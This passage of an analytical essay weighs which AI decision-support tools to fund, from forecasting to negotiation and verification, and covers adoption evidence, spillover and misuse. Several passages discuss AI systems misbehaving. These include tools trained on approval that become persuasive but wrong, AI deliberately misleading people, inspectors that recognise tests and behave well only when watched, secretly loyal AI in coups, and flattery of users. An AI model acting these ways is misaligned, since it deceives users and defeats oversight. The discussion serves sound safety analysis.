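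People still do essential parts of the work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes from early results on a new Epoch test that AI can't yet automate AI research. Someone who starts building an epistemic tool today can still save time by hiring good engineers, but that advantage is shrinking.

**Computing power.** Money can already replace some labour on tasks with a clear score. *Import AI 481* (Clark, 2026) describes FrontierML, a benchmark of 21 machine-learning tasks that gives AI agents $10, $50 or $200 to spend on data and computing power. The stronger agents reliably produced better models when they had more to spend.

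Serious research costs much more. OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August, at list prices. By October the figure was $2,400, according to OpenAI's November follow-up, also called *Research acceleration* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users ran up as much as $23,000 a day. A charity with ten researchers who each used $2,400 a day would spend about $6 million over 250 working days, before salaries.

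Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the amount of new AI computing capacity added each quarter is doubling every nine months. But AI companies have other uses for it. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the computing power allocated to training experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent in a week. Experiments on its other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed computing power. Spare capacity is therefore unlikely to reach tools for public decisions unless someone inside the company argues for them. Forethought wants advocates to start arguing for these tools now to AI companies, governments and large philanthropic funders.

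Developing a tool faster does little to make users trust it sooner, because they need time to see whether its answers turn out to be right. A forecasting system can build a public record of accuracy in a few months, but a tool that advises on rare or confidential decisions will take longer, and AI may produce several better versions before the first one has a record.

Developers can make a tool useful by relying on the underlying model's general good sense, but to make it excellent they need ground truth, a way to recognise better answers. Human experts can judge the answers, but their time becomes a larger share of the cost as AI makes everything else cheaper.

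AI judges are cheaper, but Hong reports that models in Epoch's November test preferred their own output to better human work. If one generation of AI trains the next on judgements like these, small errors could grow. Forethought calls the possible result "epistemic misalignment", in which a powerful tool leads people away from the truth without their noticing. It worries most about philosophical and other conceptual research. People find it hard to tell a clarifying idea from one that merely feels satisfying, so a system trained to please them may become persuasive instead of correct.

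Researchers could start preparing now by recording their discussions, so that later AI systems can learn how they work, or by collecting people's views on what wise decisions look like. Both happen at human speed, so having more AI labour later may not help much. Forethought also suggests designing self-play processes, in which AI systems improve by generating their own practice material. Models might learn a lot from a well-designed process before they could invent it themselves.

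### How neglected the work is

In September 2025, 80,000 Hours counted only a handful of projects building AI tools for better decisions. Parts of the field have since become more crowded. Metaculus's forecasting contest had 274 bots in summer 2026, although an entry can be one person's side project. Some tools are now so much more neglected than others that a single figure for the whole field means little.

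| Kind of tool | Who already builds or pays for it | Likely gap |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Start-ups, AI companies, traders | Effects of policies, events years away |
| Claim checking | X and other social platforms | Independent tests of popular checkers |
| Deliberation | Governments, AI companies that consult the public | Panels that are ready before a crisis |
| Negotiation | Large companies that deal with many suppliers | Talks between states, confidential verification |

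Companies mostly leave gaps where customers are few, slow to buy or unable to pay. A tool built to fill one of these gaps is less likely to be displaced by a commercial product, but a funder may have to support it for years. Forethought thinks there is probably already enough interest in investing in forecasting. It suggests that outsiders could contribute more by helping to create models whose training data stops at a strict historical cut-off date, for use in past-casting (forecasting events that have already happened without knowing the outcome).

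Forethought and 80,000 Hours differ less than they appear to on how many people the field needs. Forethought's 30 per cent of people working on existential risk would be spread over all three families of applications, while 80,000 Hours would like a "few hundred" people on decision-making tools alone. If the existential-risk field had 2,000 people (an assumption), 30 per cent would be 600, and an even split between the three families would put 400 of them on epistemic and coordination tools.

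They disagree, however, about how soon the field should expand. Because it has few established jobs, 80,000 Hours would rather have a small group try the work first and make it easier for others to enter, though it says it may be underrating the field.

On present evidence, the gradual approach seems better for general-purpose forecasting and claim checking, where companies are active and any head start is soon lost. The case for adding people soon is stronger for work that takes years of human effort, such as building relationships with governments or collecting expert judgements. As AI does more of the engineering, headcount will become a worse measure of effort. Fifty people with a large computing budget and access to officials might bring a tool into use sooner than 500 who have neither.

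## Whether decision makers would use the tools

Even an accurate tool that arrives early helps only if it changes the decisions of someone with power. Human forecasting is the best test of whether this would happen, because forecasters showed more than a decade ago that they could often beat traditional intelligence analysis, and governments and companies have had plenty of time to respond.

### What happened to accurate human forecasts

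In 2010, US intelligence agencies launched a prediction market on their classified network, where staff traded points instead of money. About 4,300 people made about 190,000 forecasts, which were more accurate than the predictions in traditional intelligence reports. Yet analysts cited the market in only 10 to 20 finished intelligence estimates before its funding ran out in 2020, according to an insider interviewed for *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022). The National Intelligence Council took over the market, then returned it to the research agency that had helped create it, which regarded running a finished system as outside its job.

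Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals about why this happened, and most gave more than one reason. Sixty per cent pointed to bureaucratic politics. No office was responsible for putting the forecasts to use, and analysts had little to gain by citing them. One interviewee thought mid-level officials might fear a system that recorded their mistakes. Fifty-six per cent said decision makers weren't interested, often because the forecasts didn't bear on any choice they faced. Forty-eight per cent said people didn't know how good the forecasts were. Only 8 per cent blamed difficulty of use, and the same share blamed a lack of transparency. The interviewees probably liked forecasting more than most of their colleagues did, since the researchers found many of them through forecasting projects.

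Four years after the market closed, Turan, Hickman and Barrett (2024), in *Collaborative Intelligence*, were still trying to persuade the US intelligence director's office that crowd forecasting is valuable.

Companies had also been slow to use prediction markets in decisions, according to *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013), which studied markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries. Google's first market wound down because its founders left and nobody really knew what to do with it, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. Google employees started another in 2020. It produced plenty of predictions, but turning them into decisions was harder, according to *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* (Schwartz, 2024).

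In *Are prediction markets good for anything* (Asterisk, 2026), the same author, who created that second market and later worked at Metaculus, reports that Metaculus has published thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over ten years with minimal effect on institutions. Public betting markets have grown enormously, but about 90 per cent of the money traded on Kalshi, one of the largest, goes on sport. Kalshi ran weekly markets on covid cases and vaccinations in 2021, but no hospital system or government health body seems to have used them. There is more demand for markets on the risk of war. During the 2026 Iran war, the clearest beneficiaries of these markets were energy traders and shipping companies, who had an immediate use for the forecasts.

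### The argument that forecasting is overrated

In 2026 a successful forecaster argued on the EA Forum, a website for people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, that donors should stop funding forecasting. *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* estimates that donors in the effective altruism movement have spent nearly $100 million on it. The author, who ranked first on the play-money market Manifold for about a year, can name results of other grants, such as hens freed from cages and lives saved from malaria, but no forecast that led to a demonstrably better decision. The post argues that if forecasts were so useful, more of the money would go to teams answering important questions and less to platforms. It also suggests that people who enjoy forecasting get stuck in it because the game feels like useful work.

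The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute replied in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* that most of the evidence of forecasting's impact is confidential. The institute says it has informed AI companies' policies on the safeguards that more capable models need, and has advised senior US national security officials. In the one case it can describe publicly, its forecasters predicted that AI models would soon reach top scores on most existing benchmarks, which helped prompt the funder Coefficient Giving to invite proposals for better ones. The chief executive admits that the field's impact has been "far from the dream".

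One sceptic answered that the companies would probably have behaved the same way without the institute. The sceptic also feared that the institute's advice might have made the companies' policies worse, because superforecasters in its 2022 tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at well under 1 per cent. The chief executive replied that the work with companies was mainly about biological and cyber risks, where superforecasters and specialists mostly agree.

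Other replies defended forecasting on different grounds. A grantmaker at Founders Pledge said the value comes from the process, which makes people ask useful questions and bring their disagreements into the open. The grantmaker doubted that any important institution would act differently on a forecast of 65 per cent than on one of 63. The economist Eva Vivalt said she now uses forecasts whenever she plans an experiment, to work out how many participants she needs. But she also wrote in the EA Forum discussion that the vast majority of institutions interested in forecasting won't do anything substantive with it.

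The replies show that powerful institutions consult forecasters, which the post understates. They contain much less public evidence that the advice improved decisions. The benchmark case is real but modest, and the institution that changed course was already one of the field's main supporters. Most think tanks would also struggle to meet the post's standard, because an adviser rarely sees what would have happened without the advice.

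### Why AI forecasts might spread more easily

Finnveden argued in a 2024 essay for Forethought that getting institutions to adopt AI forecasting would probably be easier than getting them to adopt human forecasting methods. He guesses that the human methods are useful, but not useful enough for a good forecaster with no experience in a profession to outcompete the people already in it. Those people would have to adopt the methods themselves, and professional cultures change slowly. AI developers already measure their models with numbers, so asking a model for probabilities and scoring them requires little cultural change. Institutions will also have stronger reasons to use AI forecasting as AI comes to outperform the experts it advises.

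The institute's chief executive expects AI to make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper, and to let officials ask their exact question, upload confidential documents and get an explanation. Asterisk adds that many policymakers already get information from chatbots, which can provide a forecast and discuss what to do about it. If chatbots become good forecasters, officials may start using AI forecasts without deciding to adopt a forecasting tool.

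Finnveden's argument is stronger for companies than for governments. A trading firm that ignores a better forecaster loses money to rivals, but a ministry can ignore one for years, as the intelligence agencies did. Using AI models avoids the problem of human forecasters who resist having their accuracy tracked to protect their careers, but officials might still resist tracking when a model contradicts their judgement.

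### What people do with AI advice

Experiments show that AI advice can improve forecasts, but the results depend heavily on how people use it. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024), 991 people answered six forecasting questions. Some could consult a strong model told to reason like a superforecaster, and others a strong model told to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar events happen). A control group had a weaker model that gave no forecasts. Both strong assistants improved accuracy by 24 to 28 per cent compared with the control group. One unusual question strongly affected the results. Without it, the superforecasting assistant improved accuracy by 41 per cent and the biased one by 29 per cent.

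In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025), nearly 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia, then either talked to peers or consulted ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts got worse, while those who talked to peers became more cautious and more accurate. However, the experiment used only one stock, which had recently soared, as Çelebi (2025) notes in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, so caution might not have made forecasts more accurate for another stock.

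A small pilot suggests why averages can mislead. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, recruited students and other adults in Berkeley to forecast live questions from the betting market Polymarket. They worked in teams of three, some with an AI model and some without, but each person gave their own forecast. Afterwards Ming sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

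| Forecasters | People | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used AI to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI models alone (average of four) | – | 0.055 |
| Polymarket price | – | 0.035 |

Those who used AI to check a guess scored worse than someone who always says 50 per cent, apparently because they took the model's answers as support for what they already thought. All AI users together averaged about 0.136, only slightly better than people without AI and far worse than the models alone. The groups were tiny, and Ming didn't assign people to a way of working, so better forecasters may have chosen the better method.

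Ming also tested a model that asked questions and withheld answers. Thirty per cent of its users reasoned well, compared with 21 per cent, but they rated their satisfaction at only 1 or 2 out of 10. Officials may therefore stop using the tools that make them think hardest.

In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people made a forecast and then revised it after seeing advice from an AI system. They moved about 65 per cent of the way towards the advice when it came from a company's system and 55 per cent when it came from a personal one, though the uncertainty ranges overlap widely. Someone who started at 40 and saw advice of 60 from the company's system would end at 53. People therefore used the advice without simply copying it, and their forecasts became more accurate on average in every set of tasks.

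Advice is harder to weigh when it comes without a probability, because people may not treat it as evidence of a known strength. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) used a task in which an AI advised people whether someone in an image was over 21. When people get advice without a probability, they tend to stick with their first view, and their response depends on how confident they were and whether the AI agreed with them.

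Training may help people find the right level of trust. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave 236 cadets at the US military academy West Point a target-identification task, then showed them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and let them change their answer. The cadets trusted the algorithm more appropriately than 702 similar members of the public did. The cadets are trained in both AI and military decisions, but the experiment can't show that this training caused the difference.

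Kahn and colleagues also cite earlier research, which found that people over-rely more often on automation that is consistently very accurate than on automation whose accuracy varies. As an AI forecaster improves, its users may therefore become less likely to catch its remaining mistakes.

### Use in governments and AI companies

In 2025 and 2026, armed forces adopted AI advice fastest for tasks they already performed. Kahn and colleagues write that US Central Command reportedly used the Maven Smart System extensively in the war against Iran, giving senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. In earlier use by a US army corps, 20 people with Maven matched an Iraq war targeting team of more than 2,000. Maven helps commanders find targets, but it doesn't help governments decide whether to fight.

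There is much less public evidence of AI tools shaping strategic decisions. A staff member at the Swift Centre, a forecasting consultancy, wrote in the replies to the "overrated" post that it had worked with leading AI companies and was advising a UK minister's team on a central policy. The Forecasting Research Institute lists presentations to the US Congressional Budget Office and the British science department, and says senior US security officials were interested in its finding that AI was catching up with top forecasters. In most of these cases, human forecasters gave advice or officials took an interest in AI forecasting. Neither organisation publicly identifies a strategic decision that changed because of an AI forecast.

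### Ignorance and incentives

People may ignore a risk because they don't know about it or because they gain by ignoring it. Suppose a minister can prevent a possible accident by delaying the release of a powerful AI model. The delay would do 5 points of harm to the public and 5 to the minister. An accident would do 200 points of harm to the public but only 20 to the minister, who may have left office by then.

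The minister thinks the chance of an accident is 2 per cent, and then a trusted forecaster puts it at 10 per cent. The public's expected loss from going ahead rises from 4 points to 20, so the public should now want a delay. The minister's own expected loss rises only from 0.4 to 2, still well below 5. The forecast would therefore change the minister's decision only if the minister were acting in the public's interest.

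A better tool can correct the minister's beliefs but can change the incentive only indirectly. If the forecast is public, voters may blame a minister who ignored it. Suppose this blame raises the minister's loss from an accident to 60. The expected loss is then 6, so even a selfish minister prefers to delay. But such a minister could anticipate the blame and refuse to commission the forecast, much as the intelligence officials may have avoided a record of their errors.

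Smaller incentives, such as wanting to make a good impression, also affect how people use AI advice. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), people classified images over 50 rounds with AI advice. They cared how someone they had just met would see them, and this distorted their use of the advice even when it made them less successful. An official may look lazy for always following an AI or backward for never following it.

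Some people in the intelligence agencies didn't know how good the forecasts were, and analysts had no career reason to cite them. Evidence of accuracy could have helped with the first problem but not the second. A tool can overcome an official's lack of interest by answering a question that matters to them, unless they would rather not know the answer.

### What advocates propose

Finnveden wants to start inside AI companies, or at least in close contact with them. He expects more friction in governments and would improve the tools elsewhere first, though he holds this view weakly. Several of the intelligence professionals said a project needs a senior supporter with a budget. One suggested putting forecasts in the president's daily intelligence briefing, so that other offices would compete for the same attention. Sixty per cent supported requiring analysts to mention crowd forecasts and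 explain any disagreement, but others expected analysts to end up treating this as a formality.

Early users inside institutions will want confidentiality, which makes it easier for them to share sensitive documents but also to hide an unwelcome forecast. One compromise would be to give an independent body, such as a legislature's auditor, access to the same forecasts.

Advocates also want forecasts to come with clear reasons. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, from a forecasting programme that the funder has since begun winding down, says a record of accuracy often isn't enough to convince decision makers. The interviews only partly support this. Hardly any interviewees blamed the market's failure on a lack of transparency, but most wanted any forecast they received to come with an explanation of its method. Explanations could also make a wrong forecast more persuasive, so tool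 builders should test whether explanations help users spot errors.

Tying forecasts to particular choices is the proposal most likely to overcome lack of interest. Coefficient Giving points out that few people can act on knowing that a candidate's chance of winning has risen from 45 to 60 per cent. A forecast of emissions under a specific carbon tax is more useful. Similarly, an AI company could ask how likely a serious accident would be with its present safeguards and with stricter ones. However, AI forecasters have been weaker on these conditional questions.

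Nobody yet knows how much difference such changes would make. Vivalt wrote in 2026 that she knew of no randomised trial testing whether forecasts change institutions' decisions, and that she was working on one.

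## Which applications to speed up, given the possible harms

These tools could do harm as well as good if officials come to rely on them. Work on a tool might make dangerous AI arrive sooner. The finished tool might help someone seize power, or it might have learned to persuade its users instead of informing them. These risks are much larger for some applications than for others, so funders can use them to choose which applications to speed up.

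80,000 Hours recommends projects that companies have little reason to pursue, that are unlikely to advance dangerous AI capabilities, and that help good purposes more than bad ones. It admits that choosing projects this way is "much easier said than done".

### Capability spillover

Capability spillover can happen in two main ways. A successful tool can attract attention and money to AI in general, which would bring transformative AI nearer. Building the tool can also improve a particular dangerous ability. 80,000 Hours worries that better forecasting might make AI better at planning, and that AI systems that excel at planning could disempower people.

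Suppose a project brings a tool forward by *a* months and the matching danger forward by *b* months. The tool then arrives *a* − *b* months earlier relative to the danger. But there are also *b* fewer months for other preparation, such as safety research and treaty talks, so the project can do harm overall even if *a* is greater than *b*.

The table compares two invented projects using the earlier timing model, in which the tool arrives an average of 6 months after the danger, with a standard deviation of 12 months. As before, if the tool arrives first, the chance of catastrophe falls by 2 percentage points. We also assume that each month of other preparation lowers it by 0.05 percentage points.

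| | Negotiation tool | Planning tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tool arrives earlier by (a) | 3 months | 3 months |
| Danger arrives earlier by (b) | 0.1 months | 2 months |
| Gain on the danger (a − b) | 2.9 months | 1 month |
| Chance the tool comes first (31% without the project) | 40% | 34% |
| Risk removed by the better order | 0.18 points | 0.06 points |
| Risk added by lost preparation | 0.005 points | 0.10 points |
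| Overall effect on risk | 0.17 points lower | 0.04 points higher |

The planning tool is available for one more month before the danger arrives, but the two lost months of preparation are worth more. With these numbers, a three-month speed-up does more good than harm only if it brings the danger forward by less than about 1.6 months. That limit is higher for people who place less value on extra time for other safety work.

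Forethought considers automated negotiation peripheral to AI progress. Work on it could speed up AI by adding to the hype, or slow it down by drawing talented people away from other AI work, so the net effect is probably very small. Forethought is more concerned about automating research, because success in one field may help automate others. For such applications, it would compare the benefit of having the tool early with how much better prepared the world would be if AI arrived later. It expects the case for building these applications to get stronger as AI does more of the world's important work, because going without a useful one will then be a greater loss.

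80,000 Hours thinks these projects would add very little to the billions that companies already invest. Coefficient Giving made a similar judgement when it invited proposals for forecasting and reasoning tools. It acknowledged that the projects might produce useful training data or encourage developers to chase benchmark scores, but it planned to spend only $8 million to $10 million. If companies spend $100 billion a year on AI and progress is proportional to spending, an extra $10 million would bring a year's progress forward by less than an hour.

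This argument works for hype and investment but not for ideas, because every company can copy a cheap discovery. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* released its models, code and data, so anyone can build on its training method. Training on forecasting questions also improved the models' calibration on popular benchmarks unrelated to forecasting. This spillover is mostly welcome, since people can more safely rely on a model whose confidence matches its accuracy. But better calibration might also help an AI agent judge which of its plans would work.

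Ye and colleagues divide a forecaster's shortfall into an information gap, which comes from evidence it didn't find, and a reporting gap, which comes from turning its evidence into the wrong probabilities. Better searching would help almost any AI agent, while better reporting is more specific to forecasting. Their training improved both, so some of the gain could carry over to AI agents that do other work.

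Funders can also avoid the riskiest work. Coefficient Giving asked for tools that do particular tasks, and tried not to reward the ability to deceive or act independently. 80,000 Hours thinks fact-checkers are much safer to build than tools that use strategic planning or persuasion. In his essay for Forethought, Finnveden writes that he would like to test forecasting methods on models that know nothing of the past century, which would require training them mostly on AI-written text. But he recommends against research on how to train models on such text, because it would be so useful for AI in general. He expects companies to work it out anyway.

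A 2024 forum post, *LLMs as a Planning Overhang*, objects to building better forecasters and planners at all. At the time, language models were getting good at planning and forecasting but weren't pursuing goals of their own. The post expects developers to build AI agents that do. If the first such agents are bad at planning, they might have no more influence than an ordinary person. But if they can consult excellent forecasting and planning tools, they could be dangerous from the start. The post therefore suggests speeding up agents and slowing down planning tools, so that agents arrive before the tools become too powerful.

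One commenter replied that a developer that rushes towards dangerous AI can't expect everyone else to stop when it stops. Another preferred to ban goal-maximising agents and meet demand with language models that use scaffolding. That commenter thought a ban could work because geneticists would presumably like to clone people, yet there are no human clones.

Since then, companies have built AI agents without encouragement from philanthropists, and the best AI forecasters have roughly caught up with the best human teams. It is therefore too late to ensure that capable agents come before good forecasters. The other half of the argument still matters, because an agent can consult any public tool. If specialised forecasters are only about six months ahead of general models, as Alexander estimates, a public forecaster gives an agent abilities it would soon have had anyway. A tool that invents and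 tests whole plans might give an agent much more, which supports 80,000 Hours' caution about planning.

Finnveden would also consider whose goals an ability serves. He wants to increase what developers can get an AI system to do for them, relative to what it can do for goals of its own. He therefore favours research on getting AI systems to reveal what they know even when nobody can check their answers directly.

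### Misuse and unequal access

Foresight and bargaining power help whoever has them. Forethought calls its proposed forecasting and scenario tools "double-edged swords" because people could use them to plan schemes that benefit them at everyone else's expense. If forecasts keep improving as users spend more on computing power, the richest could buy the best forecasts and use them to outmanoeuvre or manipulate others. They could then spend the profits on even better forecasts, a loop that Forethought calls "epistemic power concentration".

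The most extreme misuse would be a coup. Forethought's *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?* argues that a very small group, or even one person, could use AI to stage one in an established democracy. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with loyal AI systems, or AI developers could build systems secretly loyal to them. Senior officials could also gain exclusive access to superhuman strategic planning and persuasion, abilities that some decision-making tools would provide.

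Advocates reply that most disasters come from error. 80,000 Hours guesses that malicious actors are uncommon, and Finnveden believes that most extinction risk comes from unforced errors. Neither gives supporting data. Even if few people are malicious, the danger depends on how much harm those few could do.

Suppose errors account for 80 of every 100 units of expected harm, and malice for 20. A tool that prevents a tenth of the harm from errors prevents 8 units, so it does more good than harm unless it increases the harm from malice by more than 40 per cent. If errors account for only 20 units and malice for 80, the same tool prevents 2 units, and an increase of more than 2.5 per cent in the harm from malice would outweigh that benefit. Malice could account for most of the expected harm even if nearly everyone means well, because a handful of people might be able to seize power permanently.

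Judging by the past may also lead us to underestimate the danger of malice. Plotters have needed the support of soldiers and officials, many of whom could refuse or report the plot. If AI can replace these people, plots that would once have failed may succeed.

Some harm comes from selfishness rather than error or malice. 80,000 Hours suggests that companies pollute rivers and governments start unnecessary wars usually because of failures in fact-checking, prediction, negotiation or something similar. This is plausible for many wars, but a polluting company may know exactly what it is putting into the river and save money by doing it. Better forecasts could help the company estimate its chance of being caught, but they could also help residents prove the damage, so the overall effect depends partly on who has the tool.

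80,000 Hours also expects people to use these tools more cooperatively if AI makes everyone much richer, an idea it takes from the researcher Eric Drexler. Greater wealth would make disputes over money easier to settle, but it would help less with disputes over power, since one group can't gain control over another unless the other loses some of its own.

Forethought, 80,000 Hours and Finnveden all want many people and institutions to have access to the tools. Forethought expects that when everyone can get similar analysis, powerful people will find it harder to manipulate public opinion or exploit what others don't know. A commenter in an online discussion that Lizka Vaintrob started adds that checking whether a proposal concentrates power is often easier than devising a good proposal. This helps defenders as long as they can see what others are planning, but a plotter can disguise a plan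 so that defenders don't know what to check for.

Defenders may also get the tools too late. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that governments would probably have them before the public did. An authoritarian government could use them to entrench its power permanently and never reveal that they existed. Vaintrob shared the concern about unequal access and wanted more serious work on it.

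Equal access to software doesn't give everyone equal foresight. A large company might spend a thousand times as much computing power on a question as a campaign group could afford, and it would also have private information. Forethought acknowledges this problem in its proposal for automated open-source intelligence, which would analyse public information to work out what powerful people and organisations are doing and why. Those with inside knowledge would keep their advantage and have more reason to choose carefully what they reveal. Forethought still guesses that the tool would do more good than harm, because people could learn much more from information that is already public.

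Wide access can also help attackers. One tool that Forethought proposes would read an institution's rules and look for ways to abuse them. Legislatures could use it to fix their rules, but a would-be dictator might find a loophole with it first. Forethought thinks the tool could be very beneficial if everyone has it and its use is transparent. But exploiting a loophole might take days, while amending a constitution to close it can take years. Builders could reduce this risk by reporting serious weaknesses to the institution before publishing them, as security researchers often do with software.

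Other tools are designed to give outsiders power over institutions. Forethought suggests that AI could compare an institution's internal records with its public statements, then report any contradictions to an oversight body without revealing the records. It gives the example of the British Post Office, where a faulty IT system called Horizon led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions. Developers could first test the idea on public records from old cases, such as the emails of the collapsed energy company Enron.

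Powerful institutions would have reasons to resist this kind of oversight, and some could falsify the records they hand over. Giving an oversight body continuous access to more data might require new laws. The AI could also produce false accusations, so Forethought suggests letting the accused supply more evidence.

### Tools that learn the wrong target

Developers improve a tool by rewarding answers that score well on some measure. If the measure is slightly wrong, a powerful tool can get very good at the wrong thing. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people aim for it.

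Short-term forecasting is the application least at risk from bad training, because developers can eventually check forecasts against what happened, and the Brier score rewards honest probabilities. Developers can still train a forecaster badly, but these checks can reveal the problem.

One example is the reward division that made Ye and colleagues' models overconfident. In a simplified case, they show that a model trained this way learns to report probabilities in proportion to q/σ, where q is an outcome's true probability and σ is how much the model's scores vary when that outcome happens. Suppose two outcomes have chances of 70 and 30 per cent, and scores vary twice as much for the less likely one. The model then learns to give the likelier outcome 82 per cent. Its developers can spot the mistake once enough events have resolved, because events it rates at 82 per cent happen only 70 per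 cent of the time.

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* trained models to name an answer, such as the next prime minister of Ukraine, and give the probability that it was right. Rewarding only correct answers made the models' probabilities worse. Rewarding only a version of the Brier score made the models explore too little on hard questions. Under that score, if an answer has a probability p of being right and the model reports p, it scores p² on average. An answer with a 10 per cent chance therefore scores 0.01, barely more than the zero the model would get for reporting no chance. The project combined the two rewards.

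These checks get weaker as forecasts extend further ahead or cover more than single events. A scenario-planning tool might simulate a political crisis hundreds of times, with one model acting as a "game master" that determines how events unfold. Forethought warns that any bias in the game master would affect every scenario, and that nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until that year. In the meantime, a coherent scenario may seem convincing.

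An AI forecaster that people trust too much could also change the events it predicts. If it forecasts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure, and the forecaster would still score well for accuracy. Forethought thinks people would have to trust AI forecasters a great deal before this became a serious problem.

This problem is worst for AI for philosophy and moral research, because no event will show whether a moral argument was right. Developers may have to reward the arguments that people find helpful or convincing. Suppose an AI writes 100 arguments, and half of them are sound. People approve 70 per cent of the sound ones and 50 per cent of the unsound ones, so 58 per cent of the approved arguments are sound. Training then makes the AI more persuasive, and people approve 95 per cent of both kinds. The approval rate has risen from 60 to 95 per cent,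 but the share of approved arguments that are sound has fallen from 58 to 50 per cent. Developers who see only the approval rate would think the tool had greatly improved.

Mistakes of this kind could be very harmful. Forethought describes scenarios in which people hand the universe over to digital minds that aren't conscious, or fail to give conscious ones the moral consideration they deserve. A tool could mislead people into such mistakes without having any goals of its own, and a power-seeking AI system could do so deliberately whenever people couldn't check its answers.

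Researchers can still test for some signs that an AI is misleading people. Finnveden would measure whether it is better at persuading people of true claims than of false ones, and he cites a test in which the models of the time seemed to be better with true claims. He also suggests checking whether an AI tells different audiences contradictory things. Researchers could also quiz people on a topic after they discuss related matters with the AI. If people consistently do worse than before, the AI may be misleading them. A quiz needs known answers, though, so it can't directly test a moral claim.

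Coefficient Giving proposes asking a model to justify its answer, then changing the factor it cites. If the answer stays the same, the stated reason probably wasn't the real one. It also wants better measurements of how much models flatter their users, because companies have little incentive to remove mild flattery that often pleases customers. These tests can catch a tool that is inconsistent or insincere, but a tool that passes them all can still be consistently wrong.

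### Comparing the applications

The table combines these risks with the earlier findings on markets and adoption. The ratings are rough judgements, and two versions of the same application could differ a lot.

| Application | Market gap | Ground truth | Ease of adoption | Spillover | Misuse | Relevance to decisions about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Small for the next few months, large for the effects of policies | Strong over months, weak over years | Medium: a record is easy to build but easy to ignore | Medium: may improve planning | Medium: helps anyone with a plan | High |
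| Claim checking | Medium: few independent tests | Strong with official sources, weak on disputed claims | Medium: needs platforms or public trust | Low | Medium: a biased checker could mislead many people | Medium |
| Deliberation | Medium: few panels ready for a crisis | Weak: agreement is easier to measure than good decisions | High for consultation, low for binding decisions | Low | Low if the process is open | Medium |
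| Negotiation | Small in business, large between states | Medium: clear in test games, unclear in real talks | High in business, low in diplomacy | Low | High if talks are secret | High |
| Verification | Large | Medium: testers can plant violations, but real cheats adapt | Low: needs very high reliability | Medium: may help AI spot tests | Medium: could also police a cartel | High |
| AI for philosophy | Large | Very weak | Uncertain: people may trust it too easily | Low to medium | Medium: could persuade people of falsehoods | High in the long run |

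Verification gets a medium rating for spillover because one of its hardest requirements is an AI inspector that notices when a government shows it a fake data centre or false records. Forethought suggests starting with a system that tries to tell real environments from counterfeit ones. But an AI that is good at this might also recognise when safety researchers are testing it, and behave well only during the test. Builders could reduce the risk by training a separate inspection system and not publishing the training data.

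Spillover and misuse should count for more than the other columns because they can leave the world worse off, whereas a tool that nobody adopts only wastes its funding. A serious risk of spillover or misuse could justify rejecting a project that does well in every other column. Funders can also ask for a safer version, such as a forecasting tool that estimates the effects of proposed laws instead of one that devises strategies for its user.

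### Why advocates have different priorities

Finnveden gives forecasting the most prominence. He is excited about projects such as forecasting benchmarks, automatically generated questions, and ways to test models on past events. This priority depends on his beliefs that bad judgement by powerful people causes most of the danger, and that AI can get better at understanding the world without getting equally better at building technology. Coefficient Giving was also more confident about forecasting than about other reasoning tools, and expected to fund more forecasting projects.

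Forethought thinks forecasting probably attracts enough investors already, so it would concentrate on data for testing forecasting. Much of its difference from Finnveden may come from timing, because Finnveden wrote in 2024 and the field has since become more crowded.

80,000 Hours lists forecasting among the promising tools, but its warning about planning gives it a reason to prefer fact-checking. The difference from Finnveden's view depends on how much forecasting skill carries over to planning. Researchers could investigate this by giving a model long planning tasks before and after training it to forecast.

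Forethought gives coordination more weight than Finnveden does because it thinks better coordination may be close to necessary for a safe transition to advanced AI. Otherwise, competition will push developers to race. Finnveden's essay is about epistemic tools, so it doesn't reject coordination tools. But if better beliefs alone would more than halve the risk of an AI takeover, as he estimates, coordination tools would have less risk left to reduce. The two priorities depend on different assumptions about whether rivals who understood the danger would still race.

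Forethought expects companies to pay for coordination tools that speed up facilitation, negotiation and arbitration. It sees a stronger case for philanthropic and government funding of tools for confidential verification and public oversight. These tools may need large upfront investments, and their benefits are widely shared. 80,000 Hours also values verification highly, and suggests that having good verification tools a few months earlier could let companies or governments settle safety commitments before they develop dangerous systems.

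On claim checking, 80,000 Hours focuses on the low risk of spillover, while Forethought worries mainly about trust lock-in. These views are compatible, since a fact-checker can add almost nothing to dangerous AI abilities and still gain too much influence over what people believe. Finnveden suggests that an independent organisation test popular AI systems for truthfulness. This would partly avoid both problems, because the organisation wouldn't have to build a more capable model or persuade the public to adopt a new one.

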